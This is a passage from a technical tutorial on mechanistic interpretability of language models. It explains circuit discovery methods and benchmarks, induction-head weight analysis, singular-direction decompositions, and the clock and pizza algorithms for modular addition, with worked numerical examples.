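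A harder test is whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that under mean ablation the circuit's answers matched GPT-2 small's on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model gets right but only 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 under mean ablation and 0.644 under resampling. Adding 63 pairs of a head and a token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on fresh prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. So the circuit's 26 heads are a good account of how the model succeeds at this task, but its failures arise mostly from heads or positions that the circuit leaves out.

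### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, and several methods now automate the search. Most score edges, which are the connections from one component's output to another's input.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, explains that ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts from the full graph, tests each edge in turn, and removes it if the metric stays within a set tolerance. ACDC measures every effect by patching instead of approximating it, which requires a run of the model for each edge tested. The result depends on the tolerance and the metric. Because ACDC is greedy, it may drop one of two redundant edges and keep the other only because of the order in which it tested them.

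Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with calculus. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a small change:

```
EAP score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric
```

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges. EAP's estimate can be badly wrong when the logit difference doesn't change linearly with the activation being patched. Suppose the logit difference is 4h when the activation h is below 1 and stays at 4 above that, and that h is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value of h lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the gradient at h = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

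EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over points between the clean and the corrupted value. In this example the gradient is 0 over half of that range and 4 over the other half, so the average is 2. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives −4, the correct answer. Using more points takes more computation. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default, but the method still scores each edge separately, so it can miss heads that matter only in combination. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests another variant, RelP, which changes the rules for passing gradients back through the network.

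Learned masks take combinations of components into account. Each component gets a gate between 0 and 1 that blends its own activation with the one from the other prompt. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the right answer, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. Training can be unstable, and each new circuit size usually requires a new mask. *Matryoshka attribution* (MAttr; Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty and picks a random number of components to keep at every training step. A single training run then ranks all the components, and researchers can cut the ranking at any circuit size.

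*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) applies soft gates to attention heads alone and sorts the heads into facilitating, interfering and irrelevant ones according to their effect on the task. The method needs no prompt templates or labelled answers, only text on which to measure next-token prediction, so it suits behaviours such as mathematical reasoning for which nobody can write neat pairs of prompts. However, a facilitating head might serve any part of the task, including grammar. A contrastive version is meant to isolate particular parts. In Llama 3 models, Nam and colleagues found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role often depended on which others were active. A label such as "irrelevant" may therefore hold only for one setting of the other gates.

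None of these methods shows what a head does. Zhang and colleagues also found that automatically found circuits for the indirect-object task, like the hand-made one, fail to reproduce many of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, an ACDC circuit of 402 edges reproduced 11.8 per cent of the errors, and an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 41.7 per cent but needed 6,498 edges.

### Standing on the MIB benchmark

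The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares these methods on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Faithfulness is a ratio that equals 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full model. MIB measures it at circuit sizes from 0.1 per cent of the network upwards and summarises the resulting curve with two scores. CPR is the area under the curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and 1 (lower is better).

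Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on MIB's private test set. These are some of the scores for the indirect-object task:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen 2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
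| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Integrated gradients clearly help on Qwen, where plain EAP's CPR is about 0.25, the value Arora and colleagues calculate for a random ordering. Averaging several methods improves CPR further, and filtering out edges whose scores change sign between samples slightly improves CMD.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A higher score means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is easy to achieve by leaving out components like the negative name movers. The CPR and CMD columns must describe different circuits, since a curve with an average height of 2.43 is at least 1.43 away from 1 on average. Presumably the CPR circuits include only components that help, while the CMD circuits also include those that hurt.

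In September 2026 MAttr led the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. This score shows that MAttr is very good at finding components that favour the right answer, but a circuit with more than five times the model's logit difference is a poor copy of the model. Arora and colleagues note that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits. They propose a measure that counts right answers and gives small circuits more weight, and MAttr also does well on it.

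A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested a rival method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set. JuntaLearner patches whole sets of components, from large to small, and holds some later components fixed so that they can't compensate. One untuned run beat MAttr's published circuits on CMD. It also did better on how much of the behaviour disappears when one removes the circuit, and on how little that removal damages other tasks. These are better measures than CPR for someone who wants to know how a model works.

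### Prompt families

All the methods so far average over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles them all the same way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) checked this for the indirect-object task by tracing a separate circuit for each prompt. The method, ACC++, needs only one run and no corrupted prompt. It splits a head's W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It then removes the most influential combinations of component and direction until the head stops attending to the token in question. Repeating this for each earlier head gives the circuit.

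The circuits fell into clear clusters, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call prompt families. GPT-2 small had two, divided by whether the indirect object came before or after the subject at the start of the sentence ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more families, which were smaller and followed the wording of the template.

Both of GPT-2 small's families use name mover 9.9, but it receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and 9.9 attends to the marked name. When the indirect object comes first, the signals are more general cues about repeated structure. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model wrote and judged them, and 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small passed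 the test for having a meaningful label. Circuits can also look different but work alike, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found. But the difference in the signals 9.9 receives is stronger evidence of different mechanisms than a difference in which edges a search kept.

A high faithfulness score would not reveal such families. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as good as circuits found for each task separately. Yet the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the separate box circuit 0.12 on addition, so the circuit from the mixture combined two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues suggest scoring the edges for each prompt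 and grouping prompts with similar scores before looking for a circuit in each group.

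## Reading a head's function from its matrices

Patching shows that head 5.5 of GPT-2 small matters for the indirect-object task, and its behaviour on random text suggests that it is an induction head. Neither result identifies the weights responsible. To find them, one works out what the head's matrices would have to contain for the head to do its part of the algorithm, then checks whether they contain it. Induction is a good example to learn from because the algorithm is short but needs more than one head.

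### Why induction takes two heads

Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. Induction finds the earlier "Ms", moves one token on, and predicts "Okafor". In RASP, with `select` limited to the current and earlier positions, the program is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
match    = select(previous, tokens, ==)
next     = aggregate(match, tokens)
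```

`previous` holds the token before each position, `match` marks the positions where that token equals the current token, and `next` copies the token at the marked positions.

A head in the first layer can't compute `match`. The residual stream at "Okafor" contains only that token and perhaps its position, so no key computed from it could encode that "Ms" came before. An earlier head has to copy "Ms" one place forward before a later head can compute `match`. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a two-layer model without MLPs, where a previous-token head in the first layer feeds the keys of induction heads in the second.

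Write W_OV[1] for the previous-token head's OV circuit, W_QK[2] and W_OV[2] for the induction head's circuits, and e_j for the embedding of the token at position j. If the first head attends only to the previous token, and one ignores all other components, the residual stream at position j is e_j + W_OV[1] e_(j−1). Putting this into the formula for the second head's attention score gives four terms:

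```
score(i, j) =  e_iᵀ W_QK[2] e_j                               tokens alone
            +  e_iᵀ W_QK[2] W_OV[1] e_(j−1)                   K-composition
            +  (W_OV[1] e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK[2] e_j                 Q-composition
            +  (W_OV[1] e_(i−1))ᵀ W_QK[2] W_OV[1] e_(j−1)     both
```

Two heads compose when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote. It can do this through its keys (K-composition), queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition). K- and Q-composition affect where the later head attends, while V-composition affects what it moves. A V-composed pair behaves like one extra head with the OV circuit W_OV[2] W_OV[1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head, and found by ablation that virtual heads contributed little in their two-layer model.

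Induction requires the K-composition term to be large when the tokens at positions i and j−1 are the same, and small otherwise.

Another algorithm gives the same predictions through Q-composition. The first head attends from the second "Ms" back to the first one and copies its position, and the second head then attends one place after that position. The first head's OV circuit must therefore be able to move positional information. *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the mechanism, points out that it can't do so in models that add positions only to the inputs of queries and keys, unless the model reconstructs the positions. GPT-2 adds positions to the residual stream, so it could use either algorithm, and seeing a head behave like an induction head does not show which one is in use.

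### A toy version with three tokens

This example uses a vocabulary of a, b and c, and a residual stream of nine numbers, three each for the current token, the previous token and the output. The rows and columns of the matrices below follow that order. I is a 3-by-3 identity matrix and 0 is a block of zeros.

```
W_OV[1] = [ 0 0 0 ]    W_QK[2] = 10 × [ 0 I 0 ]    W_OV[2] = [ 0 0 0 ]
          [ I 0 0 ]                   [ 0 0 0 ]              [ 0 0 0 ]
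          [ 0 0 0 ]                   [ 0 0 0 ]              [ I 0 0 ]
```

W_OV[1] takes the current token at the attended position and writes it into the "previous" slots. W_QK[2] compares the current token on the query side with the previous token on the key side. W_OV[2] copies the attended token to the output. Multiplying W_QK[2] by W_OV[1] and expanding the product in tokens gives a matching table:

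```
                   token before the key
                     a    b    c
current token  a  [ 10    0    0 ]
               b  [  0   10    0 ]
               c  [  0    0   10 ]
```

Suppose the input is c, a, b, c, a. The current token is the last a, and only the third position, which holds b, comes immediately after an a. That position scores 10 and the other four score zero, so softmax gives it 99.98 per cent of the attention and the head copies b.

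A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it can't give each token its own dimension. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives a more general construction, in which the second head's key matrix is a sum of one term per token. Each term pairs the token's embedding with the vector that the previous-token head writes for it. If the embeddings are nearly at right angles, the resulting table looks much like the one above, with small errors off the diagonal.

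### Checking a trained head for matching and copying

For a trained pair of heads, the two tables to check are

```
matching table = W_Eᵀ W_QK[2] W_OV[1] W_E
copying table  = W_U W_OV[2] W_E
```

Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and under the induction algorithm the diagonal entries should be large. With 50,000 tokens, nobody can look through all the entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise each table by its eigenvalues. If M is the copying table and Mv = λv for a positive number λ, then attending to the mixture of tokens v raises the logits of the same mixture. The mixture might have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, whereas a copying table should have mostly positive eigenvalues.

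The copying table's eigenvalues take little compute to find. The table passes through the head's 64 dimensions, so it has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads because their K-composition was large, but a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign, so the positive eigenvalues are additional evidence for the algorithm. The matching table is more useful for distinguishing induction heads from other heads, since 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model also copied.

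Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying, however. Consider this table for two tokens:

```
               attend to a   attend to b
logit of a   [     −1            −2     ]
logit of b   [      3             4     ]
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to token a lowers a's logit. The eigenvalues of any matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, here 3, so they show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A useful additional check is to count how often a token's own logit is among those it raises most, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2's name movers.

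Researchers can also look for operations other than copying this way. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scored heads in six language models on 20 predefined operations without running the models. The scores correlated with the heads' actual outputs, and Elhelo and Geva used them to find heads for some operations that earlier studies had missed.

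### Measuring composition between heads

The matching table needs a candidate for the earlier head. Elhage and colleagues look for one with a composition score, which for each kind of composition is

```
K:  ‖W_QK[2] W_OV[1]‖  / (‖W_QK[2]‖ ‖W_OV[1]‖)
Q:  ‖W_QK[2]ᵀ W_OV[1]‖ / (‖W_QK[2]‖ ‖W_OV[1]‖)
V:  ‖W_OV[2] W_OV[1]‖  / (‖W_OV[2]‖ ‖W_OV[1]‖)
```

Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the toy model, the K score is 10√3 / (10√3 × √3), or 0.58, and the Q and V scores are zero.

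A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated random matrices score about 1/√d, where d is the width of the residual stream, which is about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. The upper limit is 1, but two heads that share all 64 of their dimensions and weight them equally score 1/√64, or 0.125. A pair that shares a single heavily weighted direction can score higher.

The norm is also easy to miscalculate. A software library that Elhage and colleagues wrote reordered the matrices in a product when computing its norm, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for norms. Their corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows two induction heads reading the output of another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

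Composition scores work less well in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that this is partly because the score depends on how strongly each head weights its directions. Their projection kernel ignores that strength and measures only how much the space one head writes to overlaps with the space another reads from. Its value ranges from 0 to 64 for heads with 64 dimensions.

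In a two-layer model, the kernel was high for both previous-token heads paired with the top induction head and low for every other pair, while the composition score identified only one of the two. In GPT-2 small, the kernel also connected previous-token heads such as 4.11 to induction heads. But heads 4.11 and 4.7 had high values with many later heads, so a high value is not specific to induction. The kernel for keys also leaves out the first head's W_V and the second head's W_Q, so it can show that the second head is able to read what the first writes, but not that the two compare matching tokens.

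### Splitting a head into singular directions

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple terms, each built from two directions and a strength:

```
W_OV = Σ_n σ_n o_n v_nᵀ
W_QK = Σ_n λ_n q_n k_nᵀ
```

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies this to the image-and-text model CLIP. It explains that each OV term has a direction the head reads from and a direction it writes to, and that the singular value σ_n gives the strength of the connection. A QK term adds λ_n (q_n · x_i)(k_n · x_j) to the attention score, so it affects the score only when the current position has a component along q_n and the earlier position has one along k_n. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms in each sum. Because a head can read from one direction and write to another, the method also suits heads that don't copy.

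Merullo and colleagues used it to reduce noise in the composition score by scoring each term of a head separately. In the S-inhibition heads, which steer name movers away from the repeated name, one or two terms scored far above the rest. For the connection to name mover 9.9, one term of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's terms. Removing the highest-scoring term usually weakened 9.9's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent, though it made little difference for head 7.3. Replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of a single direction could switch 9.9 between the first and second names in the sentence. This fits the earlier finding that these heads pass on a position.

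The term that matters most to a head's function need not have the largest singular value. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-composing term of each S-inhibition head, head 9.9's average preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, compared with 0.04 when they kept only the term with the largest singular value.

The method did not work for induction, where no single term of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its connection to induction head 5.5. The toy model suggests that this is because matching every token with itself uses all the directions about equally, whereas choosing between two names needs only one direction. It also shows that the decomposition may not be unique. All three nonzero singular values of W_QK[2] are 10, so any three directions at right angles to each other within the token slots would work as well as a, b and c.

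Whether singular directions correspond to features therefore depends on the head. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained toy models in which a head had to attend whenever certain pairs of features occurred. With one pair, the trained W_QK had one large singular value, and its two singular directions matched the two features. They proved that the match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. In a larger toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs matched, partly because training had moved the relevant features to right angles.

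Each of those 20 pairs also had a different target strength, which avoids the problem of equal singular values. Nobody knows the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella instead tested whether a few singular directions account for most of an attention score, as alignment predicts. The results agreed with this prediction, which makes singular directions good candidates for features but doesn't establish that any particular one is a feature.

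### Several computations in one head

If the terms of a head respond to different things, the head may have several functions. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for this in GPT-2 small by learning a mask over the singular directions of every head and MLP. On the indirect-object task, they removed about 91 per cent of the directions and still got an exact-match rate of 77 per cent. The rate was only 33 per cent on a number-comparison task. The directions they kept reproduced the model's behaviour better than the same number of directions chosen by singular value.

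They then examined head 9.6, one of the name movers. Its first singular direction responds almost entirely to the first token of the text. The seventh separates names (average activation +3.5) from words for actions such as "went" and "gave" (−4.4). The 28th also responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. For "Kevin", the activation was 5.22 at the first mention and 2.07 at a later one.

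The evidence does not quite show that these are three separate computations. The decomposition returns directions at right angles whatever the head does, and the seventh and 28th directions both respond to names. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. It would help to remove one direction at a time and show that only the function attributed to it gets worse.

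*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) partly does this for Llama 3.2-1B. In head 25 of layer 11, the second QK term connects words such as "pumpkin" to earlier mentions of holidays such as "Halloween", while the first concerns phrases like "from" followed by a place. Setting the second term's singular value to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". A language model wrote the descriptions of these terms, and many of the descriptions scored highly at predicting which text activates the terms. Cho and colleagues do not count the high scores as evidence, because such methods also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The ablation is better evidence, but it would be more convincing if they had also measured whether the term for places still worked afterwards.

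### Obstacles to reading the matrices directly

The tables and decompositions describe products of weights, and in most language models four things separate those products from what a head actually does.

**Normalisation** divides each position's residual stream by a number that depends on the input. On the query side, this multiplies all of a position's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention sharper or flatter. On the key side, the factor differs between positions, so it can change which position scores highest.

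**Rotary position encoding**, which Llama and many other recent models use, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. The score then becomes

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ R(j − i) (W_K x_j) / √64
```

where R(j − i) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. A head has a different QK matrix for each distance, and someone looking for a previous-token head should use the one for a distance of one. Cho and colleagues work from a formula without the rotation, so their QK terms strictly describe a distance of zero.

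**Earlier MLPs** change the head's input. Multiplying by W_E assumes that the head reads token embeddings, but after one MLP the residual stream contains much more. For heads that respond to single tokens, it helps to start from the stream after the first MLP, as Wang and colleagues did. Later layers cause a similar problem with the head's output. *Traveling Words* (2023) compared the singular directions of OV circuits with token embeddings and found readable patterns in all but three of the heads in layer 11, in one head in layer 5 and in none in layer 0. The heads in layer 0 receive almost unprocessed embeddings, so they are probably hard to read because they write for later layers and not directly for the logits.

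Softmax depends only on the differences between a position's scores, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change its attention. A large entry in the matching table therefore leads to attention only if it is larger than the entries for the other tokens in the text. Elhage and colleagues note that entries for different query tokens aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to rescale them.

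### Large weights without a function

Even without most of these obstacles, a weight can be large for no useful reason. The small model that Turner and colleagues described in August 2026 has none of them except softmax, yet it still has interference weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions". Its original 2.9 million weights expand into 331 million virtual weights, which fall into six families. Three lead to the logits from tokens, from MLP features, and from tokens through attention. Two lead from tokens to features, one directly and one through attention, and the sixth contains the QK weights. The expansion is exact except for a small error in the learned features, which Turner and colleagues correct separately.

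They score each virtual weight w in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, in either direction. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, the formulas are

```
effectiveness(w) = ½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p)
helpfulness(w)   = average of [ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is correct ]
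```

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. The last part, sw, counts only at positions where the target token is the right answer.

These formulas show how a large weight can have little effect. Suppose a weight adds 3 to the logit of some token whenever its source is active with s = 1. If the token has a probability of 0.2, the weight's effectiveness is ½ × 9 × 0.16, or 0.72. If other paths have already pushed the probability down to 0.001, the same weight's effectiveness is 0.0045, about 160 times smaller.

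This is roughly what happens to the weight from "IN" to "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E", the right continuation of "ACETYLCHOLIN", second.

Large weights can also cancel out. One MLP feature in the model activates mainly on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights on the direct path come from token positions, but the path through attention has nearly opposite weights from the same positions, so the two add up to roughly a constant. Position therefore has little effect on the feature, although the direct weights alone make it look important. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it activating on those. The direct weight from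 the line break itself is small and easy to overlook.

A large virtual weight, composition score or top singular value is therefore not evidence of a function. The case for induction heads is stronger because their weights have the pattern expected from the algorithm, with matching and copying along the diagonals, and the heads carry out the algorithm on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Ranking weights by effectiveness works better than ranking them by size, but it is imperfect. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, it lowers the rank of meaningless connections to Arabic script but leaves some of the most harmful weights among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, and those in the middle of the range are mixed.

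Most of the virtual weights have little effect on the loss. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raises it by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), from a total of about 3.4, and removing 85 per cent raises it by 0.07. But keeping only 1 per cent, which would leave about as many weights as the original model has, seriously damages the model's predictions.

The number of helpful weights is a bigger obstacle to reading the whole model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were tiny. Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4 per cent provide 90 per cent of the total benefit. That would still be about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model has, and finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. They doubt that a better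 score would reduce the number much. The cause may be the use of individual tokens and features as units, because the same model can need many weights in one set of units and few in another.

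## A complete worked case: addition on a clock face

Induction heads and name movers are parts of models whose other weights remain mostly unexplained. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) traced an algorithm through nearly all the weights of a small trained transformer. The model adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it returns the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Telling the time works the same way with 12, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

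### The model and its task

The model reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and predicts the answer at the equals sign. It has one layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four heads of 32 dimensions each, an MLP of 512 neurons and no normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other 70 per cent, which it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Memorising the training pairs would not have let it answer the unseen ones, so it must have learned a more general procedure.

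### The algorithm by hand

The procedure places each number x on a circle at the angle wx, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Going past p completes a full turn, which leaves the position on the circle unchanged, so the remainder needs no separate step. The algorithm is:

```
1. Embed:    cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb)
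2. Combine:  cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
             sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score c:  cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Add the scores for several frequencies
```

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51 degrees, and the first two steps give

```
cos(5w) = −0.22    sin(5w) = −0.97
cos(4w) = −0.90    sin(4w) = −0.43

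cos(9w) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
sin(9w) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) =  0.97
```

The score of each candidate c is therefore −0.22 cos(wc) + 0.97 sin(wc). The table also gives the scores for k = 2:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
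| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest by only 0.38, and adding a second raises the margin to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out.

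### Which matrix performs which step

Nanda and colleagues found that the model uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They matched its parts to the algorithm as follows:

| Part of the model | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | Turns each number into sines and cosines | Only 6 of 56 possible frequencies have a noticeable size, and later parts use 5 of them |
| Heads 0 and 2 | Multiply waves in a by waves in b, at frequencies 35 and 52 | A wave of one frequency explains 99 per cent of the variance in each head's attention, and each OV circuit writes almost only that frequency |
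| Heads 1 and 3 | Make the embeddings larger | Their OV circuits are nearly identical and contain all five frequencies |
| MLP | Produces cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) | For 433 of the 512 neurons, sines and cosines of one frequency and their products explain over 85 per cent of the variance |
| W_U W_out | Scores each candidate c | Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its norm |

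W_out is the MLP's second matrix, so W_U W_out maps neurons directly to logits.

A head can multiply because its output is a share of attention times a value. The last token is always the equals sign, so the query never changes, and each QK circuit reduces to a table with one score per number. In this model, those scores follow a wave, so the share of attention on a is roughly one half plus the wave at a minus the wave at b. In heads 0 and 2, the OV circuit writes a wave of the same frequency, so multiplying the share of attention by the value gives products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

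When either head 1 or head 3 attends more to a, the other attends more to b. The two heads write nearly the same thing, so their total is a plain sum of terms for a and terms for b. This leaves no head to do the multiplying at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the MLP must do most of it there. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products are present in the MLP's activations, but they did not show how the neurons produce them when all each neuron does is set negative numbers to zero.

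As evidence for the last step, each of the ten waves in W_U W_out has a matching direction in the MLP's activations. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Ablations then tested whether the model relies on these frequencies. The intact model's loss on unseen pairs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more models trained from different random starting weights gave similar results, but their key frequencies were different, and each model had three or four.

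Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to look for the algorithm in earlier versions of the model. When they kept only the key frequencies, the loss began to fall thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The sudden improvement came while weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, was removing what the model had memorised. Barez and colleagues consider grokking the most complete demonstration so far of tracking a mechanism as it forms.

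The account does not describe 79 of the neurons well, and it ignores the path that bypasses the MLP. Removing that path left accuracy unchanged but nearly quadrupled the loss, although the loss was tiny to begin with.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a very similar model can add in another way. They worked modulo 59 and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose heads always give every position the same weight. Both models reached 100 per cent accuracy, and both arranged the numbers on circles. But heads with constant attention cannot multiply a by b. They can only add the two embeddings, or average them:

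```
(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)
(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)
```

This average is the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the regions for different answers look like slices of pizza. The line lies at half the angle of a + b, and the MLP has to double that angle. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure "pizza" and the one that Nanda and colleagues described "clock". For one frequency, the logits are

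```
clock:  cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza:  |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The additional factor depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give 2. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other, which puts their midpoint close to the centre. With k = 2, the pizza scores are 0.62 and 0.90, so the second frequency makes up for the low score that 6 + 3 gets at the first.

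Zhong and colleagues saw this dependence when they kept only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the pizza model's accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and it failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, while the clock model reached 100 per cent.

Distance irrelevance is the measurement that best separates the two. It is the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the logit depends almost entirely on a − b, as in a pizza. The pizza model scored 0.17 and the clock model 0.85. A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. In a pizza only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99 per cent in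 the pizza model and 33 per cent in the clock model.

How well a formula fits is weaker evidence. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculated that clock terms explain 81 per cent of the variance in the logits of a perfect pizza. (The figure is 8/π², the squared average of the additional factor divided by the average of its square.) A researcher who hadn't considered the pizza could easily take that fit as proof of a clock. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the clock formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits, which is too much for a pure pizza.

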